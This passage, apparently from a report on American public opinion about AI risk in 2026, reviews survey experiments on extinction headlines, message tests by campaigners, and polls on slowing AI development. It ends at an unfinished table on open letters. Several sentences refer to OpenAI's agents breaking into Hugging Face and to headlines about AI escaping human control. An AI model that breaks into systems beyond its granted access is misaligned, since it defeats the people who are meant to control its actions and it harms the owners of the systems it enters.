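The companies slowed down that autumn. OpenAI paused training in September and Anthropic later put off pretraining, but neither company named the news coverage as its reason.

By that test, the wave of warnings deserves less credit for the pauses than its timing suggests. OpenAI's own security incident that month is enough to explain its pause, and the company had already paused some training in August, before Coxon had said anything. Anthropic's pause is harder to attribute, because a chief executive who delays a model looks responsible when everyone is talking about the danger but may just look slow in a quiet month.

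Governments had done less. The White House accord remained voluntary, and Coxon's temporary ban had not become law. The promise of embedded evaluators is the easiest consequence to follow up, because Anthropic and OpenAI both made it publicly and it should be clear whether each has let outsiders in. A reporter could ask them every few months who the evaluators are, what they are allowed to see and whether they can publish without permission.

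## Experiments on how headlines and arguments affect readers

Survey experiments can test whether reading a news story changes people's views, because the researchers decide who reads what. Jacob Coxon's warning got more than 100 million views in September 2026, but a view count doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Content studies don't measure readers' reactions either. A poll might find that people who had read about Coxon were more worried than people who hadn't, but it wouldn't show whether the news had worried them or worried people had been more likely to read it.

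### How a survey experiment works

Researchers recruit people, usually online, and split them into groups at random. One group reads a text, known as the treatment. The control group reads nothing, or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Since chance decided who read the text, the groups should start out with roughly the same mix of ages, politics and worries about AI. If their answers then differ by more than chance would normally produce, the text is the likely cause. The effect size is the difference:

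effect = average answer in the treatment group − average answer in the control group

For a yes-or-no question the effect is in percentage points, and for a rating it is in points on the scale.

Asking people the same questions before and after a message is easier, but the results are harder to trust. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity was 70 percent afterwards. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. But these people had chosen to attend and knew what answer one of the speakers wanted, so a random sample of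 the public might have reacted quite differently.

### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

The largest experiment on news about AI risk tests whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, as Nirit Weiss-Blatt and many others complain. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this demand and disputes it.

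*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into premises. One is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which cause the distraction. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush to build AI made people more afraid. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone.

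The complaint could be about readers, who may be able to worry about only so much, or about institutions, which have limited money and staff. A survey experiment can test only the claim about readers.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three studies

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran that test on 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific:

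- February 2024: 3,000 Americans
- May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons
- June 2024: 4,800 Americans

Each person in a treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group saw only headlines about existential risk, another saw headlines about immediate harms, and a third saw headlines about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content more than in tone.

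Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, present harms and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each outcome. They later realized that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

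The table shows how the answers of people who saw the extinction headlines differed from the control group's.

| Outcome | Scale | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

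Some of these differences could be luck. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and testing 69 false predictions at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce three or four apparent effects by chance. After they adjusted for this, both figures in the first row and the February rise in the second remained statistically significant. The other figures did not, although the May drop of 0.42 came very close.

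The extinction headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, without consistently reducing their concern about present harms. In February that concern rose slightly, perhaps because alarming news about AI makes people warier of it in general. Participants in the June study rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

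The 0.42-point drop in May is the best evidence for the other side. It may be a contrast effect, since losing a job can seem less serious right after reading about human extinction. The June study didn't reproduce it. The reported p-value implies a margin of error from about −0.18 to +0.40 for the June estimate, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely. But a simple average of the two results is about 0.15 points below zero, and a small drop remains possible.

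#### From scale points to people

It is hard to picture what a rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale means. Suppose 100 people read the extinction headlines. Their ratings would add up to 28 points more than if they hadn't read them:

0.28 points × 100 people = 28 points

An average increase of 0.28 could mean that 28 out of 100 people moved up one step, say from 3 to 4, or that 14 moved up two steps. It could also mean that 40 people moved up one step and 12 moved down one.

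Arguments about AI risk commonly raise some readers' estimates of the danger and lower others', judging by *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The poll asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed them an argument, and asked again. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it, and the average rose by only 1.3 percentage points. Some of the changes were probably accidental, since answers changed more when people used a slider, on which it is hard to hit the same number twice.

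A count of people who became more worried can mislead. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants wider public education about AI risk, 56 percent of participants became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading one article about superintelligence. The pilot had no control group, so we can't tell how many of them would have changed their answers without reading the article.

#### What the studies leave open

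*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites the experiment as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded more mildly that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

Readers can worry about two things at once, but editors have limited front-page space, legislators have limited time, and funders have limited budgets. For example, when Britain's AI taskforce made safety research a key focus in 2023, something else may have received less of its attention, and a survey of newspaper readers could not detect that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly concludes that the experiment is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise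 and regulators' attention.

The studies also measured the effect of a single set of headlines. They can't show how long the extra concern about extinction lasted, or whether a reader who saw such headlines every day for a year would lose interest in algorithmic bias.

### Jobs and the demand for government action

Campaigners usually want readers to support a policy, which is a bigger step than becoming worried. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. The treatments were short statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology.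 A third statement combined the two.

In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants intervention | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

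The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64 to about 71 percent. Most people already wanted this, so there weren't many left to persuade. The effects were similar in all three countries and across the political spectrum.

The statement didn't make people more likely to act, though. About 43 percent of the whole sample said they were willing to sign one of three real petitions on Change.org, but only around 3 percent did. None of the statements tested produced more activists, which Battiston and colleagues think helps explain why politicians had said so little about AI.

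The statement also increased people's general desire for action much more than their support for any particular law. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation. Someone who reads that AI will create jobs may still conclude that the government should oversee it.

### Campaigners' own message tests

Several groups that want stricter rules have tested messages themselves. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, concluded that talk of extinction is the wrong way to get people involved. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by foundation staff and coauthors, reports a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and messages about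 existential risk ranked last.

The foundation's explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and connect more easily with dangers close to their own lives. The ranking fits that explanation, but a forced choice can't show that any message changed anyone's opinion, and some message has to come last even if all 18 work. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines affect readers. Both results could hold if the headlines make catastrophe seem more plausible without making people want to call their representative.

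The case for jobs messages is weaker than the ranking suggests. Battiston and colleagues directly measured willingness to sign a petition, and their pessimistic statement about jobs didn't increase it. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed a similar problem in focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

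Appeal also varied by group. Existential risk did slightly better with people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

The break-in at Hugging Face has since given campaigners a real incident to talk about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August, in which conservatives and liberals used dials to register their reactions as they listened. The firm recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then describing the break-in, and discussing catastrophe last. It says this order works with both conservative and liberal men and women. That may be right, but the focus groups had no randomized comparison, so the order itself remains untested.

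### Arguments, experts and human-like language

The poll by AI Impacts compared ten arguments for AI risk, and the argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. That argument gave 5 percent as an example of the risk that experts see, but participants' average estimate before reading anything was 24 percent, so mentioning experts may have lowered some people's estimates. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did better than arguments about a powerful new kind of agent.

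The researchers included an eleventh argument as a control, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. The researchers call the poll small and scrappy, and this result suggests that ratings are a poor measure of whether an argument persuaded people.

Critics of AI coverage often object to wording that makes software sound like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this objection on Americans between January and May 2026. They edited the same articles into two versions. One said nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on losing control of AI, replacing workers or safety testing. This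 result is a reason for caution about the "AI anxiety" index described earlier, which counts sentences with AI as the actor.

A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risk. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The first result is more reliable because Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading. They changed their questions about testing, which could account for some of the drop in confidence. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive, although that is the fear such articles most often try to raise.

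### Rivalry with China

Companies and their allies have spent heavily on the message that America must beat China, but there is little experimental evidence on whether it works. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes an experiment on messages about an arms race between the two countries. It concludes that communicators who warn of such a race have to explain the policy trade-offs. The report came out more than three years before ChatGPT, when those trade-offs were far more abstract.

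Recent polls include the trade-off in the question. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, paired most policies with the strongest objection to them and asked several questions in more than one form. The 1,007 likely voters surveyed chose mandatory safety standards whenever these were an option.

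Such answers suggest that regulation still gets more support than the China argument when people hear both sides in one sentence. They don't show how many people the China argument persuades. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample the same question without mentioning China. None of the experiments discussed here measured whether any message changes support for a pause in AI development, which some of the best-known open letters asked for.

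### One message and months of news

Most of these researchers asked their questions within minutes of showing people a text. Battiston and colleagues also surveyed 2,991 of their participants again a couple of months later and found that the statements no longer made any detectable difference. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error was around five percentage points, so an effect of two or three points could have remained undetected. The effect may have faded by itself, or other news may have outweighed it, such as Donald Trump's election win and the collapse of the German government in the meantime.

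People also read more carefully in experiments than in everyday life. Battiston's participants couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test. Most experiments also show each person only one side. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument in its first round, 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger and only 7 raised it. That round had just 40 people, but readers in the autumn of 2026 could easily find counterarguments too. Someone who saw Coxon's prediction could also have seen Gary Marcus doubting that the technology was so advanced, or a paid video about beating China.

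Experiments may also understate the influence of the news, because the control group has usually heard the message before. Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw their five headlines about a year after the heads of the leading companies had signed the statement on extinction. If coverage during that year had already persuaded most of the people who were open to persuasion, five more headlines would have had little effect, even if the coverage as a whole had a large one. The Harvard audience fits this pattern, since newcomers raised their estimates and none of the self-described experts did.

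These findings may also be out of date, because all the randomized tests described here took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when headlines about AI escaping human control were still mostly predictions. The registry entry for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* describes a trial in which participants watched videos and answered questions on subjects including AI regulation. The trial ended on June 27, 2026, two weeks before the break-in.

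## Opinion polls on AI risk and the pace of development

In the five weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the headline figures from three polls put the share of Americans worried that AI could wipe out humanity at 63, 73 and 33 percent. Opinion is unlikely to have swung that far in a month. The pollsters asked different questions and offered different answer choices, and the headline figures used different cutoffs for who counted as worried.

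### Samples and margins of error

A pollster questions about a thousand people to estimate what a whole population thinks. Ideally, the pollster picks them at random. Ipsos (2026) conducts the ABC News/Washington Post polls on a probability-based panel, whose members it selects randomly. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports the answers of likely voters from web panels, whose members usually volunteer.

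Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by weighting it. If a sample has too few young men, for example, each young man's answer counts for more. But weighting can't fix a difference that nobody measured. If people who volunteer for online surveys are fonder of technology than the general public, a volunteer panel will understate worry about AI, however carefully the pollster balances age and education.

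The margin of error describes how far a result could be off through the luck of the draw. At the usual 95 percent level, it is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people who give a particular answer and n is the number of people sampled. Pollsters normally set p at one half, which gives the largest margin. The formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for the 1,320 adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey from June and July. Weighting makes a poll less precise, because some people's answers count for more than others'. Annenberg put this effect, called the design effect, at 1.67, and multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives its published margin of about 3.5 points.

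A poll's margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from sampling. Fox News warns readers of its polls that question wording and order can also influence results. In polls about AI, wording often affects the results more than sampling does.

### Three questions about human extinction

The 63 percent comes from an online poll of 2,064 adults that the London research firm Public First conducted for Politico. (The firm is not the American political group of the same name that Anthropic helped to fund.) The poll ran from September 13 to 15, starting the day after Amodei called for slower development. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) lists the three answers that make up the 63 percent, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

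The 73 percent figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 33 percent figure comes from the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, which ABC News described in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, published by The Pulse of NH. The table follows these accounts, which paraphrase the poll questions.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What people rated | Answers |
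|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September 13–15 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | Their concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 9–13 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk 33% |

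Politico's headline figure combines three answers, Quinnipiac's combines two, and ABC's uses only one. If we count only the strongest answers, the figures are 37 percent for Politico (almost certain or significant), 38 percent for Quinnipiac and 33 percent for ABC. In Politico's poll, 22 percent saw little or no risk, close to the 25 percent in Quinnipiac's who were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

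Chance could explain some of the remaining gap. The margin for a difference between two polls is:

margin for the difference = √(first margin² + second margin²)

The stated margins of error are 2.2 points for Politico and 2 for ABC, so the margin for the difference between them is about 3 points, slightly less than the gap of 4. But Politico's 2.2 is what the simple formula gives for 2,064 people, so it probably doesn't account for weighting, and the true margin may be larger. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults with a margin of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Its 5-point gap with ABC is also slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

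Wording could easily explain the rest. ABC's poll asked about extinction alongside other risks. In that poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Extinction may seem remote next to those. "Extinction" is also narrower than a threat to survival, which could include a disaster that most of humanity lived through.

The agreement at the top may be partly coincidence, though, because concern isn't the same as a probability. A person can reasonably be very concerned about a 2 percent chance of human extinction, or may think extinction quite likely and have stopped worrying. What counts as "significant" also depends on the stakes. A 5 percent chance of rain is insignificant, but most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing.

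Roughly a third of American adults seem to regard the danger as serious, and about a quarter seem to mostly dismiss it. The rest are somewhere in between, and a poll's headline depends on which side they are grouped with. Landymore's headline called a majority "terrified", although the largest group within that majority had called the risk only moderate. By coincidence, 63 percent is also the share of people in Politico's poll who did not call the risk significant or almost certain, so an editor could have used the same poll to report that most Americans see no significant risk.

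A better question would set a deadline, as Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, did in April 2023 when it asked 2,444 American adults separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took another approach and asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent picked nuclear war. A person who worries about AI might not pick it only because they worry more about three other things.

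Asking people what they imagine happening would also help. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. Some of the 73 percent may be thinking of terrorists or governments rather than a superintelligence that escapes control.

### Slowing down, stopping and safety rules

In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Other polls support this and show how much backing for a stop depends on the other options offered.

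In a Politico poll that offered two choices, 48 percent agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted development to continue, and 22 percent didn't know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, only 30 percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent said they should slow down.

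Many people who prefer a pause to full speed would probably accept something milder. Campaigners for a pause can accurately cite the 48 percent figure, and their opponents the 30 percent. In both polls, people who want restraint outnumber those who want to carry on as before.

Two more polls point the same way:

- The Associated Press-NORC Center questioned people in late September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
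- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development and 13 percent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That leaves almost a third who were unsure or gave no answer.

Safety rules for AI companies have more public support than any particular pace of development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. It is hard to oppose such standards in the abstract, and respondents weren't told who would write them or what they would forbid. A bill would have to specify both, and would probably lose some supporters as a result.

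The argument about beating China didn't persuade most people in these polls. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 percent said the opposite. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China.

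News reports sometimes get these findings wrong. Pointer (2026) reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that about half of respondents thought "the government's support" was about promoting innovation. The Los Angeles Times reported more clearly that about half said promoting innovation should be a high priority for the government. Pointer's version presents what people want the government to do as what they think it is doing.

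### Companies, parties and generations

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and only 3 percent said they had a lot. Yet in Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing. These results are compatible, because people can think an executive's fear is sincere and still not want that executive in charge.

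Americans attribute both good and bad motives to AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent said the companies were trying to replace human workers, the same share said they were trying to give themselves more power, and 71 percent said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances.

The public trusts politicians little more. In the ABC poll, 26 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 19 percent trusted Republicans more and 49 percent trusted neither. The parties had been roughly level in April. The AP-NORC poll, about two weeks before ABC's, had them almost tied at 23 and 21 percent, so the Democrats' lead was either recent or too small to show up in every poll. In both polls, about two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Donald Trump was handling AI.

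Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies between polls. Pointer reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Politico's poll compared people by their 2024 vote and found a smaller gap, with 17 percent of both Kamala Harris's and Trump's voters calling the destruction of humanity almost certain. The gap may have grown as Trump dismissed the warnings, or people who call themselves Republicans may just be more loyal to him than his voters as a whole.

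Younger adults are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. In ABC's poll, 65 percent of people under 30 said AI is bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. The AP-NORC poll found a similar gap: 70 percent of people under 30 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 60 percent of those 60 and older. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation, because earlier polling by CBS News (2026) showed that young people are more likely to use AI and to say they understand it.

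But a differently worded question can reverse the age gap. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports on a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 91 percent of baby boomers and 74 percent of Generation Z wanted companies to get AI right, even if progress was slower, rather than rush and risk mistakes. Older people may have been endorsing patience in general rather than expressing a view about AI.

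### Whether opinion changed in September 2026

To find out whether the September warnings changed opinion, we need questions that pollsters asked both before and after. Such questions exist for general attitudes to AI:

- Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives results going back to 2021 for whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.
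- Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Barron (2025), in *Quinnipiac Poll*, reported the result for April 2025, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) the one for March 2026.
- Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society.
- Annenberg and ABC asked very similar questions about whether the government does too little to regulate AI.

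| Answer | Results |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| More harm than good (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
| Government does too little (Annenberg, then ABC) | 65% (February–March 2026), 68% (June–July 2026), about 67% (October 2026) |

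None of these shows a clear jump in September. The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose three points from August to its highest since the series began, but chance alone could easily produce a rise of that size with 1,277 people in the September poll and, assuming it was similar, about as many in August. The Quinnipiac figure fell slightly, also within the margin of error.

Answers to the regulation question are perhaps the best evidence that opinion was stable. Annenberg's summer poll and ABC's October poll both found that 80 percent of Democrats said the government was doing too little and that 22 percent of all adults said it was doing about the right amount. The news between the two polls included Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, and OpenAI's decision to hold back a model.

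Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. It has barely changed in the three years since, although AI systems have improved and media coverage has grown. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. Over the same year, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

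Worry rose in the Quinnipiac polls but stayed flat in Pew's. The answer options may explain the difference. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did so in June 2026. Someone who became slightly more worried could stay in that group, while Quinnipiac's question would push them to choose between harm and good.

These series can't show whether September changed beliefs about extinction in particular, because none of them includes a question about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, completed on June 3, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. ABC's figure in October was 33 percent, but the six-point difference could come from the wording or the sample. In the June poll, the question was how likely extinction was, while ABC's was about the size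 of the risk and was put to all adults.

Polls can detect real changes in opinion, and people seem to change their minds faster about nearby data centers than about AI in general. Annenberg surveyed people in late winter and again in summer, including 1,241 who answered both times. Across the two full samples, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, with a margin of error of about five points on the change. Expectations of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed. In October, 72 percent of respondents to an ABC poll opposed a data center in their community, but that poll doesn't seem to have offered the neutral answer that a quarter of Annenberg's sample chose.

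All these polls are American, and there is much less evidence on what people elsewhere think about superintelligence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI published from 2011 to early 2025. About 28 percent presented research on the United States, compared with 9 percent on Britain and 8 percent on China. Almost none of the studies dealt with AGI, so they provide little evidence on whether the Chinese or British public shares American fears.

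### Polls that campaigners pay for

Advocacy groups commissioned some of the best-known polls on slowing AI. Five months after the March 2023 letter asking for a pause, a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute found that 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, as Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* notes that the institute advocates "a more cautious path".

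Hiring a respected polling firm helps ensure a sound sample, but the questions can still be biased. In the survey that TIME described, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach", which meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. The other option was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Few people will choose that option if it seems to give terrorists those tools. A client can also publish only the favorable results without readers knowing that others were left out.

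Two years after the institute's poll, Reuters and Ipsos asked a plainer question and got much the same answer, with 73 percent putting safe and responsible development ahead of staying ahead. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reported in spring 2026 that 71 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was moving too quickly, close to the institute's 72 percent in 2023. The institute's wording was slanted, but it doesn't seem to have created the public's caution.

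The Future of Life Institute (2025) polled Americans about superhuman AI and published the results in October 2025, the same month as the open letter asking for a ban on superintelligence. On who should determine how such systems develop, respondents ranked international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations above technology companies, which came fourth. For guidance on AI safety, respondents trusted university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody.

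The institute campaigns on AI risk and pays for media projects about it, so it has a stake in these answers. The answers are consistent with what Quinnipiac, a university with no such campaign, found about company leaders. But the two pollsters asked about different things, and people who distrust chief executives don't necessarily want an international body in charge.

### Whether people know enough to answer

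A common objection to polls on superintelligence is that most people have hardly thought about the subject. In April 2025, only 12 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, and 17 percent said they knew hardly anything. These self-assessments measure confidence more than knowledge. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its October poll, brought up the film *Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI was going to land.

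The objection dates back to at least 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers are "non-attitudes", which people make up on the spot to be polite. He had noticed that the same people often gave different answers to the same question a couple of years apart.

Annenberg's survey allows a similar test because it reports the correlation between the answers each person gave to the same question four months apart. A correlation of 0 means that the first answer doesn't help predict the second, and 1 means that it predicts the second perfectly. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. People's opinions about AI were therefore about as stable as their reports of using it, although some people's use will really have changed between the two surveys.

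The test makes the public's views look slightly more settled than they are. The correlation for AI's expected effect covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because it leaves out anyone who answered "not sure" in either survey. Those people are the most likely to have no settled view.

People also distinguish between subjects, which they wouldn't do if they were just expressing a mood. In Annenberg's survey, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16 percent a negative one, while for personal privacy the figures were 6 and 69 percent. Many also said they were unsure when a question was unclear. Thirty percent were unsure how AI would affect "U.S. competition with China", the highest share for any of the 13 subjects. Many of those who did answer may have understood that question in different ways, since a negative effect could mean that America falls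 behind or that the rivalry gets worse.

Polls give mixed evidence on whether public caution about AI comes from ignorance. The Future of Life Institute found that people who knew more about current AI were more likely to support stronger regulation. Annenberg compared people by how much they used AI and found a weaker pattern in the other direction. Among heavy users, 63 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71 percent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Only 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 percent of non-users. These results could both be right, because using a chatbot every day isn't the same as understanding how it works. By either measure, most of the people who know AI best want more regulation.

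Since 2023, pollsters with different questions and clients have kept finding that more Americans want AI to slow down than speed up. But opposition to data centers rose by 12 points in four months, and support for a pause depends on the options respondents are given. Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of The Argument, which published Jain's poll, said that opinion on AI is still forming and that "nothing is stable or stagnant," which is probably true of opinion on particular policies but less true of the general outlook.

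Stable poll answers show that people hold the views they report, but not that those views are correct. If the public consistently rates extinction as a serious risk, that is not new evidence about how AI systems behave, and the estimate could easily come from films or headlines. Polls are more useful for deciding how much danger to accept in exchange for faster medical research, because that question depends on values as well as technical knowledge.

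### How much people care

Salience is harder to measure than opinion because people can call almost anything important. One solution is to limit how many issues they can choose. In Jain's June poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

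The title of Jain's article says that these voters "don't care", which is too strong, since someone who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, does care about it. People may also not name AI as a priority because they think no politician can do anything about it, as Theusch seemed to think when he said he had no way to control it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their lives. This fits the data centers, which are the most visible part of the industry for many people.

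Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls showed that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade* but gave little warning of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans. If he is right, the low priority voters gave AI in June 2026 was a poor guide to how they would respond to a crisis. Reuters and Ipsos found that by September 20, most Americans (69 percent) had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. That is high for a technology story, but people who follow it closely may still vote on other issues.

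## Letters, protests and the lobbying of lawmakers

Some people do more than tell a pollster that AI should slow down. They sign letters, march, write to their representatives or lobby for a living. Their campaigns leave a record of demands, names and votes, so what they asked for can be compared with what they got. That record probably overstates their success, because successful campaigners publish impact reports and unsuccessful ones mostly stop without writing one.

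### The open letters

The Future of Life Institute organized the letters of March 2023 and October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

| Date | Demand | Some of the signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
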